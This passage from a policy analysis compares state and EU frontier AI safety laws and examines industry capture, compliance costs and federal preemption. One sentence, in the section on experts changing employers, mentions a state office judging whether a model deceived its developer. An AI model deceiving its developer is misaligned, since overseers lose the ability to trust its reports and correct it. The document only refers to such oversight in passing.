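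Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). "Illusion" seems too strong. A programmer who works on an unrelated product can still use California's general whistleblower law to report that the company has broken its safety framework, because SB 53 makes breaking it illegal. But the programmer lacks SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that is legal. The text also refers only to employees, so outside testers and contractors probably don't qualify.

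Even covered employees have this protection only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or posts on X. The employees' letter had asked for the freedom to go public once other channels had failed, which SB 53 does not grant. The EU's whistleblower directive comes closer. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, and it can protect people who go public after the authorities have failed to act. It also covers contractors and former staff.

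### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment noted at the time that this version would bar the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes and signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). The final text dropped the bar on risky releases, as California had done, and most of what remained resembled SB 53.

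New York did keep two stricter features. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Fines for repeat offenders can reach $3 million. The safety reports the state receives are confidential. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange them through a platform financial regulators already use.

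Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. It is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Incident reports go to both the state emergency agency and the attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The law also strengthens companies' internal channels for whistleblowers and stops local governments from making their own AI rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

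| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time if life is at immediate risk | 24 hours | | 24 hours |
| Distinctive feature | First to take effect | Oversight office | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which the state makes companies disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them. But the Illinois audits are weaker than financial audits, because a safety auditor will largely be checking a company against a framework the company wrote itself, rather than against standards that apply to everyone. The audits should still catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run, which California's law can't guarantee.

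The three laws are similar enough that a company can prepare for them together. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Support also comes from the political right. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Congress could still override all three laws.

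### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is in this category. Developers of these models have to assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply, but the act still applies to companies that don't sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

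The code requires more than SB 53 in several places. Signatories must use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and send the regulator a detailed report on each model. They must initially report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its type. They have five days to report the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. Companies that had a model on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

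The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three state laws together are moving American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. The paperwork is comparable, but SB 53 gives California's officials no power to test a model or order its withdrawal. The EU also relies more on an informed regulator and less on an informed public than SB 53 does. Under the code, companies send their full reports to the regulator and have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk, so European readers may see less than Californians do.

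### What the companies still decide

Under SB 53, a developer decides which dangers to test for, how thoroughly to test, what result would be alarming and how to respond. Suppose one company promises to run 40 tests and to halt if any goes badly, while another promises only a review by senior managers. The first would break the law if it ran 39 tests, but the second would comply just by holding the review. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the questions California still has to settle in implementing the law. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

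Companies also keep most of the control over how they are checked. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to outside assessment, but it does not require any outside assessment. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and the act provides for no routine inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will therefore depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. If a company promises ten tests, runs eight and publishes a reassuring summary, the state may never find out unless one of the few people who know about the missing tests reports it.

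## Whether the companies capture their own regulation

SB 53 leaves so many decisions to AI companies that a sceptic may suspect they designed it themselves. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its rules or its regulator in its own interest. In debates about AI, people use the term for two nearly opposite complaints. The exclusion complaint is that large labs want heavy regulation because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. The dilution complaint, which has much better evidence, is that the large labs weaken each bill until it requires only what they already do.

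### An industry as the buyer of its own rules

In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He argued that an industry gains more from rules that keep new firms out than from cash subsidies, because new firms would enter to take a share of the cash. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

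Voters put up with rules that favor an industry at their expense because each voter loses so little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $1 each and earns five companies $15 million each. The public loses $100 million in total, which is more than the $75 million the companies gain. But a company will spend a million dollars lobbying for the rule, and nobody will give up an afternoon to oppose it and save $1. Politicians who help the industry receive votes, campaign contributions and jobs for party workers in return.

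Stigler claimed too much, as a ProMarket essay on his article's fiftieth anniversary points out, because some regulation plainly hurts the industry it covers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a stricter test in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it, so a good law is not capture even if companies wanted it.

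Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in early 2024, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies gain important influence through agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13, and control of information in nine. Experts pointed out, for instance, that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Only four named donations, though more surely would after the 2026 elections. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

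### Do large labs want to keep small ones out?

The charge that AI companies want regulation to exclude competitors spread in May 2023, when Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Stigler would have expected an established company to want licensing, because a regulator can refuse a newcomer a licence. Even a rule that improves safety can drive out small firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the American banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to close. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year (an invented figure), that is 5% of revenue for a company earning $100 million and 0.05% for one earning $10 billion.

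No American state has passed a licensing law for frontier models. California's SB 53 gives officials no power to keep a developer out of the market, and its main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A company earning $100 million would avoid most of the cost of complying.

The large companies' behaviour since 2023 also doesn't fit the charge that they want regulation to keep out newcomers. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill, though it offered a good opportunity to create a legal barrier. Experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition in only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews, and one of those experts thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

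A more plausible version of the charge came from a former congressional staffer, who told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework for two years when it endorsed SB 53. But the competitors who had to catch up were mostly other large developers such as xAI, and the public benefits when they publish frameworks too.

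Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some companies and investors that warn of capture, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, because they would profit from having no regulation at all. The firm's two founders have since helped pay for a campaign for light regulation, as has OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. His contribution would be hard to explain if OpenAI planned to use strict rules to protect itself.

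### How the bills got weaker

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared six state bills with European rules and industry proposals. It found that the strictest bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Several of the requirements that did not become law would have helped outsiders check what companies say.

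| Requirement | Where it appeared | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed the bill, and none of the newer state bills revived the idea |
| Outside evaluation | SB 53, from July 2025 | Legislators removed it before passage |
| Outside evaluation | First version of New York's RAISE Act | Legislators removed it after fierce opposition |
| Whistleblower protection | First version of the RAISE Act | Legislators removed it |
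| Route for adding smaller developers that prove dangerous | Earlier draft of SB 53 | Legislators dropped it |
| Outside evaluation | Illinois's law | Legislators kept it |

Companies clearly influenced these laws. It is harder to show that the result went against the public interest, which is the other half of Wei and colleagues' test. A legislature may copy industry practice because it is sensible, or because nobody else has tried anything. CSIS describes the rules as evolving together, with many of the same companies, academics and campaigners taking part in California, Brussels and elsewhere. Companies could also produce the same outcome without lobbying, by controlling information, since a legislator can hardly require a test that companies have never disclosed.

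The best evidence that SB 53 was diluted is the removal of its requirement for outside evaluations. The expert report that Newsom commissioned called such evaluations essential, and legislators added the requirement to the bill a month later, then took it out. Illinois has since passed a law that requires them, so the idea was politically possible. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, though, and they may turn out to be expensive and useless, which would suggest that California's legislators were right to drop the requirement.

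It would be wrong to say that the surviving laws ask nothing new. Late system cards like those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 would now probably break California's law. A company that used to publish by choice can no longer stop. But the law mostly raises the laggards to the level of the leaders, and the leaders chose that level. CSIS calls the measures with the widest support the "minimum common denominator" that everyone involved could accept. (OpenAI's position had changed by late 2026, when it asked for a stronger SB 53.)

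### What the money bought

Companies spend fairly little on registered lobbying. In the third quarter of 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, Anthropic spent $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, both company records. Nvidia spent $1.9 million and Meta $5.8 million.

AI companies and their investors spend far more on politics in other ways. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and a few rich individuals ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that don't have to name their donors.

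Two networks with opposite aims received much of this money. The figures below come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit |
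| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| New York primary in June | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |
| Competitive races in November | Lost all three | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |

Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. The group's largest expenditure in the November elections was $4.8 million in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

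Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts South Carolina as the only competitive race Leading the Future entered, whereas Gage also includes House races in Montana and North Carolina. They agree that the network lost every competitive race it entered. The effect of the money is hard to judge because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Party seems to have mattered more than money in Public First's results too, since most of the Republicans it supported lost.

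AI-focused super PACs that want more safety rules or less corporate power over AI outspent those that want light regulation. Gage puts their spending at $44.4 million and $27.9 million respectively, for a total of $72.3 million.

The money may have bought influence despite the networks' losing record. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated just before the election that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent mostly in safe seats, where its money could not change the winner. It was most likely seeking goodwill from people who were going to be in Congress anyway. Donors can also influence legislators by threatening to fund their opponents, but the election results probably weakened the industry's threat. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less and thinks strong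 federal legislation is much more likely.

Anthropic's money raises a different problem, because the company has funded a network that supports legislators who write the laws regulating it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress with help from that network, Public First. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's gift on elections, but a group that receives $40 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive personally gave the network another $1 million. This funding is close to what Stigler described, but Wiener had written a much stricter bill before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and nothing suggests that he softened his views to please a donor.

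Stigler thought politicians would follow a majority's strong preferences and ignore its weak ones. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, so they have strong preferences about some parts of the industry. They don't have strong preferences about whether an evaluator should be independent. Public pressure can therefore protect a popular safety bill from defeat but do little to stop someone from removing a clause in committee.

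### Experts who changed employers

Companies can also gain influence by hiring the people who write or explain the rules. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of SB 53 lists 18 writers and advisers. According to its footnotes, three of them changed jobs after working on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law.

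Cuéllar's move matters most because he was one of the three leaders of the 2025 expert report that preceded SB 53. It shows that a company covered by the law values the people who understand it best. That isn't evidence that he shaped the report's advice to suit a future employer, and the report's support for the outside assessments that legislators later removed suggests he didn't. Experts who might one day want a job at a lab may still avoid annoying the labs, and a list of employers can't show whether they do.

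Chen's move may even help. An office that has to judge whether a model deceived its developer needs staff who understand such models, and Wei and colleagues recommend building more technical expertise in government. Few people have this expertise, so a ban on moving between companies, research groups and the state could leave the state without competent staff.

Wei and colleagues' interviewees described a more troubling case. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. The Carnegie footnotes show only job moves, whereas in this case the favour sought is also on record.

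### Can companies capture their critics?

Public pressure has no single regulator to win over, but companies can pay for some of it. Transformer reported in *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* that Build American AI, a pro-AI group, was promoting its list of more than 500,000 supporters after spending at least half a million dollars on advertisements to get it, or roughly a dollar a name. The people who signed may well have meant it, but the length of the list reflects the group's budget more than public opinion.

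Campaign advertisements can hide what the donor wants. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examines more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". A voter could not tell from either phrase that the money came from people with an interest in AI law.

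Journalists and academics are open to influence as well. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which journalists quoted corporate figures most often. The 25 most-quoted people and organizations included nobody from civil society. University researchers often depend on companies for computing power and funding. Birhane and colleagues also found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. This number is limited evidence of actual capture, because they count the way companies frame public debate as a mechanism, and a company can argue against a rule, rightly or wrongly, without capturing anyone. They acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs.

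Evaluators are the most exposed to company influence because they depend on the company for access. Apollo Research cannot study an unreleased OpenAI model without OpenAI's permission, whereas a journalist can write about a missing system card without it. OpenAI's terms protect unfavourable findings, but evaluators still have a reason to keep the company happy, because it decides who gets access next time. Auditors whom the company pays, as in Illinois, have a similar incentive.

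Money from AI companies funds both sides of the debate, which gives the public some protection. Anthropic and the investors in OpenAI have a strong reason to expose each other's weak arguments. They have less reason to expose weaknesses they share, so that work falls to groups like the Midas Project, which have very little money. But a company that funds friendly groups still can't stop an angry employee from resigning publicly, so companies can probably drown out their critics more easily than they can buy them all.

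### Remedies and their weaknesses

Independent verification would do the most to counter dilution and companies' control of information, because officials would no longer depend on a company's own account. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped draft the EU's code of practice, has said that companies should not "grade their own homework". But few people can do the work, and the EU code lets a company skip an outside evaluation if it cannot find suitable experts. An auditor also has little to check if the company's framework is vague. A state could reduce an auditor's conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and charging the company, but officials would then need enough expertise to choose well.

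*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes private governance instead of a central regulator, which it warns could fall under the influence of AI companies and of professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine. The warning about these professions is fair, and people who worry only about AI companies tend to miss it. But private overseers can also be captured, and Wei and colleagues include them among the bodies through which companies can influence policy.

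*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies dominate it, and officials have to rely on those companies for expertise. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against disclosure laws, which reduce the ignorance that makes officials dependent on the companies.

Campaign Legal Center wants stronger rules on disclosing who pays for political spending, and ultimately an end to unlimited spending by companies and billionaires. The second aim conflicts with the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which protects such spending as free speech. Better disclosure is easier to achieve, but the biggest donors to Leading the Future were already public and gave anyway. Donors' names also don't reveal what a company asks legislators for in private. Wei and colleagues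 note that many companies favor regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. A rule requiring companies to publish the amendments they request would expose this difference directly. Critics could reasonably reply that legislators need frank technical advice, and that companies would make their requests through trade associations instead.

A private right of action would let people outside government sue a company that breaks the law. Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's fines, so one who is timid or friendly to the companies could leave the law unenforced. But an outsider usually lacks the internal records to prove that a company skipped a test, and if no catastrophe has happened, it may be hard to find anyone who has been injured and could sue. Companies that fear lawsuits may also write vaguer frameworks or, as Grossman warned, bury readers in irrelevant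 facts. A right to sue only over documents that a company failed to publish would avoid most of these problems, because anyone can see that a document is missing.

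## Whether disclosure laws slow innovation

Many investors and trade associations, along with the Trump administration, argue that AI laws already require too much of companies and will slow them down, whereas critics who worry about regulatory capture usually want stricter rules.

Opponents of disclosure laws have a serious case. Frontier developers compete on speed, and every report takes up the time of the people who understand the model best. Publication may help rivals and attackers, each state can require something different, and Chinese competitors won't wait. Legislators may also require current practices that soon become outdated. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that start-ups would suffer most, because large platforms may have hundreds or even thousands of lawyers to deal with state rules. A Fortune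 commentary, *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), warns that innovation stops or moves abroad when compliance costs more than development. The damage would also be hard to see, since people wouldn't know that a medicine could have arrived a year earlier.

### What compliance costs

California's official estimates cover only what SB 53 costs the state. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. A critic of regulation and a supporter have each made a rough estimate of what the law costs companies.

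Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Such estimates are weak evidence. Rinehart also used an early version of the act that still required outside audits, so the estimate may well be too high for the final version.

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of complying with the toughest version of the EU's rules then under negotiation. The Future Society, which published it, is a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models. The estimate assumes that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, and that it would fail its first outside evaluation and need a second.

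The table converts Rinehart's hours into a cost at an assumed $250 an hour and compares that cost with $500 million in revenue, the level above which SB 53's main duties apply.

| Estimate | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rinehart, first year | 1,070 to 2,810 hours | 0.05% to 0.14% of revenue |
| Rinehart, later years | 280 to 1,600 hours | 0.01% to 0.08% of revenue |
| The Future Society, model trained with 10^26 operations | About €1.4 million | 0.07% of the investment in the model |
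| The Future Society, model trained with 10^24 operations | About €820,000 | 1.34% of the investment in the model |

Neither estimate includes the cost of a delayed release or a lost trade secret. But both are small, even though one comes from a critic and the other from a supporter.

Some published figures are much higher than the percentages in the table. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another estimate that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. These figures are compatible with the table because compliance costs grow much more slowly than project costs. A bill of €400,000 is 17% of a project costing €2.4 million, but only 0.02% of one costing €2 billion.

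Andreessen Horowitz's head of policy told Lawfare that small companies don't bear compliance costs in the same way as large ones. That is a good argument for exempting small companies, and SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties. Few developers of any size come near the law's computing threshold. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reported that independent analysts thought only a small number of models had reached it.

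The trade associations contradicted each other about small companies. Chamber of Progress objected that an earlier draft of SB 53, which had no revenue threshold, would burden start-ups. CalChamber and two technology associations complained in a joint letter, quoted in the California State Assembly analysis, that the bill exempted small developers, even though a company like DeepSeek can build a powerful and risky model. The second complaint is stronger, but acting on it would impose costs on the start-ups that Chamber of Progress wanted to protect.

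The joint letter also objected that a company could pay $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The $1 million is a maximum, and the penalty depends on the violation's severity. A 60-day grace period would have excused the late model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A grace period only for paperwork errors would meet the objection without excusing late safety reports.

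### Delay before release

Under SB 53, developers can release a model without waiting for permission and publish the transparency report the same day. A company that finishes its tests before release therefore loses little more than the time it takes to write up the results.

A company that releases a model before writing its model card could face a longer delay. If the law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google had taken the same time to write the card, the release would have come 22 days later. The actual delay would probably have been shorter, because a company that knows the deadline can start writing earlier. Some delay is also intended, since people used the model for those 22 days without being able to see its safety results.

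The trade associations were right that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. But the law requires only a short, plain description in the first incident report and lets the company amend it later.

### Trade secrets and security

Chamber of Progress argued that even the required explanations for redactions could expose a company's business strategies or weaknesses. But SB 53 doesn't require a company to describe a vulnerability to justify redacting it. The joint letter favored letting companies leave out confidential information altogether. Readers would then have no way of knowing that anything was missing, so companies could benefit from staying silent.

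The security objection is stronger. Large developers send summaries of internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services. The joint letter warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of these summaries, and that the law could then "unintentionally make us less safe". SB 53 requires the office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them, but a state emergency agency may not be able to keep them from a foreign intelligence service. The damage from a leak would be limited because developers write the summaries themselves and don't have to include model weights or instructions for an attack.

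According to the expert report that preceded SB 53, companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, but should handle concrete vulnerabilities carefully and first warn those who can fix them. SB 53 does not prevent companies from doing this.

Disclosure to rivals may even speed up innovation, since competitors in Ding's model may work faster after a warning. The leader gains less from being first, but the industry doesn't necessarily slow down. This gives people who fear an AI race more reason to worry than people who fear stagnation.

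### Paperwork and outdated rules

A Chamber of Progress analyst, quoted in Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". a16z's *Who Regulates AI* similarly criticizes state bills that regulate how companies build models instead of targeting harmful uses. Laws against harmful uses are needed, but they would not make a developer reveal what its tests found. A law meant to make developers honest should therefore penalize missing paperwork.

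Rinehart argued more specifically that leading companies increasingly rely on filters and monitoring around a model, so a law about the model itself is already out of date. This would be a strong objection to a law that prescribed particular safeguards, but SB 53 lets developers choose their own. It would therefore have allowed Anthropic to lengthen its testing interval, as the company did in 2024.

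The computing threshold is more likely to become outdated. The California State Assembly analysis acknowledges that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing power to build a model capable of causing a catastrophe. The law would then miss dangerous models, which is a defect, but it would not slow developers down.

### Evidence from Europe and from SB 53's first year

The best-known evidence that a technology law can drive away investors concerns the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in European and American technology companies before and after that date. European companies got fewer deals and less money relative to American ones after the law took effect, and the effect was especially strong for young companies.

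The design is fairly good because comparing with American companies controls for changes that affected technology investment everywhere. But it can't show whether the money disappeared or moved to the United States, and it measures investment rather than innovation. The privacy law is also a poor guide to SB 53. It restricts what companies of almost any size may do with personal data, which many of them need for their products. SB 53 requires a few very large developers to publish documents but doesn't restrict what they build. The young companies that were hurt most in Europe would be exempt from most of its duties.

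Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Google has released Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic has announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra. Investors have also kept funding frontier developers. This is enough to reject the prediction that innovation would stop, but it doesn't show how fast the companies would have moved without the law. The main duties began for every large developer on the same day, so, as with the Toxics Release Inventory, there is no similar group of exempt companies to compare them with. A delay of a few days per model would be impossible to separate from the effects of other changes in AI that year.

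The law's opponents also have trouble estimating its economic effect. The App Association, a trade group, warned that state AI laws would impose heavy costs, but conceded in a comment quoted by S&P Global that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

### Fifty sets of rules

a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* counts more than 1,000 AI laws that states proposed in one year, and argues that some would impose heavy costs on developers in other states with little benefit at home. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* adds that overlapping rules can make contradictory demands.

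But the figure of 1,000 covers proposals on every kind of AI, most of them unrelated to frontier safety. Only three states have passed frontier disclosure laws like SB 53, and they are much alike. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York adopted California's schedule for reporting the risks of internal models. New York will also accept incident reports made under equally strict federal rules, as California can. A lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* thinks the two laws could become the "bones of a consensus approach".

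Even Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups, sees this convergence. Its *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) finds growing variety in rules for particular uses of AI, such as workplace surveillance, but says that the rules for frontier models "coalesce". A start-up that sells hiring software in 20 states faces a patchwork of rules, while a frontier developer can mostly write one framework and one system card, and plan for the shortest reporting deadline. Illinois's audits will add a cost from 2028, and other states could still adopt different rules.

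The argument about China is partly about the patchwork of state laws. The Fortune commentary acknowledges that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation" and mainly praises its uniformity. A single federal disclosure law would be just as uniform as no law. If a developer's progress were proportional to its spending, a cost of 0.07% would set it back by about six hours a year. China would gain far more by stealing a valuable secret from a state office, so the security objection is the more convincing reason to worry about foreign rivals.

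### Federal attempts to override the states

A single federal rule that preempted, or overrode, state laws on the same matter would remove the patchwork. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but failed to impose one (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

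President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. Two of the order's instructions targeted disclosure. The list had to include laws that might force companies to report information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

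An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. To do that, the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid regulation under powers Congress has already granted, or a court ruling. In *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) predicted legal hurdles and thought the order's full impact uncertain.

A year later, the administration's efforts had changed little in law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the order, recommendations to Congress in March and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July, none of which is a statute. The commission's draft argued that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties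 group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

The threat of legal action against state AI laws may have been more effective than the legal arguments behind it. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a notice-based version. The privacy group said this removed many important safety and testing requirements. The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change, and other states were not deterred. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

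Proposals in Congress have become narrower. A bipartisan House draft in June would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft in July, would bar new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas that SB 53 and its successors cover. In November one of the act's sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one.

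Whether a federal law sets a ceiling or a floor for state rules matters a good deal for honesty. Suppose the law gave companies 15 days to report an incident. If it were a ceiling, New York could no longer require reports within 72 hours, whereas a floor would let New York keep its deadline but leave companies with some of the patchwork of state rules. A ceiling is acceptable if the federal duties are at least as strong as those they replace, but a weak one would also prevent states from trying improvements such as Illinois's audits. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, expects the threat of a presidential veto to favour light regulation.

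### Possible benefits, and the costs of public pressure

Supporters of SB 53 say that disclosure can help innovation. Newsom's office said the law "builds public trust", according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The Los Angeles restaurants with an A grade earned more once posting grades became compulsory, which gives this view some support. There is little evidence so far that this holds for AI. Most Americans still thought AI was developing too fast in October 2026, nine months after the law took effect, and users of freely downloadable models hardly seem to reward good documentation.

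In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic warned that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. A duty that binds all large developers protects those that want to be open about safety but fear falling behind competitors. SB 53 also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but only if the state provides the money.

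Public pressure has costs for innovation too, and they may be larger. SB 53 has never required a company to slow down, whereas many campaigners ask for exactly that. After Coxon's resignation, Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow its frontier development, a far bigger concession than a few weeks of paperwork. (People who think AI is moving too fast will count this as a benefit.)

Companies also find public pressure harder to plan for than legislation. Under SB 53, they know which documents they must produce and when. Under public pressure, Google and its critics argued for months over whether an "experimental" release to the public counted as deployment. Customers can also turn against a company suddenly, as they did when OpenAI agreed to supply the Defense Department. Pressure has no revenue threshold to protect small companies, and campaigners may choose a target because its office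 is nearby.

Scrutiny may also make companies promise less. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to confirm that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Confirming that their statements match should make companies more honest, but if they also become more cautious about commitments, watchdogs will have fewer promises to check.

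## The first disputes over compliance with California's law, 2026

Until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked only embarrassment, but now it also risks a fine. The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of violating the law by breaking its framework, and OpenAI has denied both accusations.

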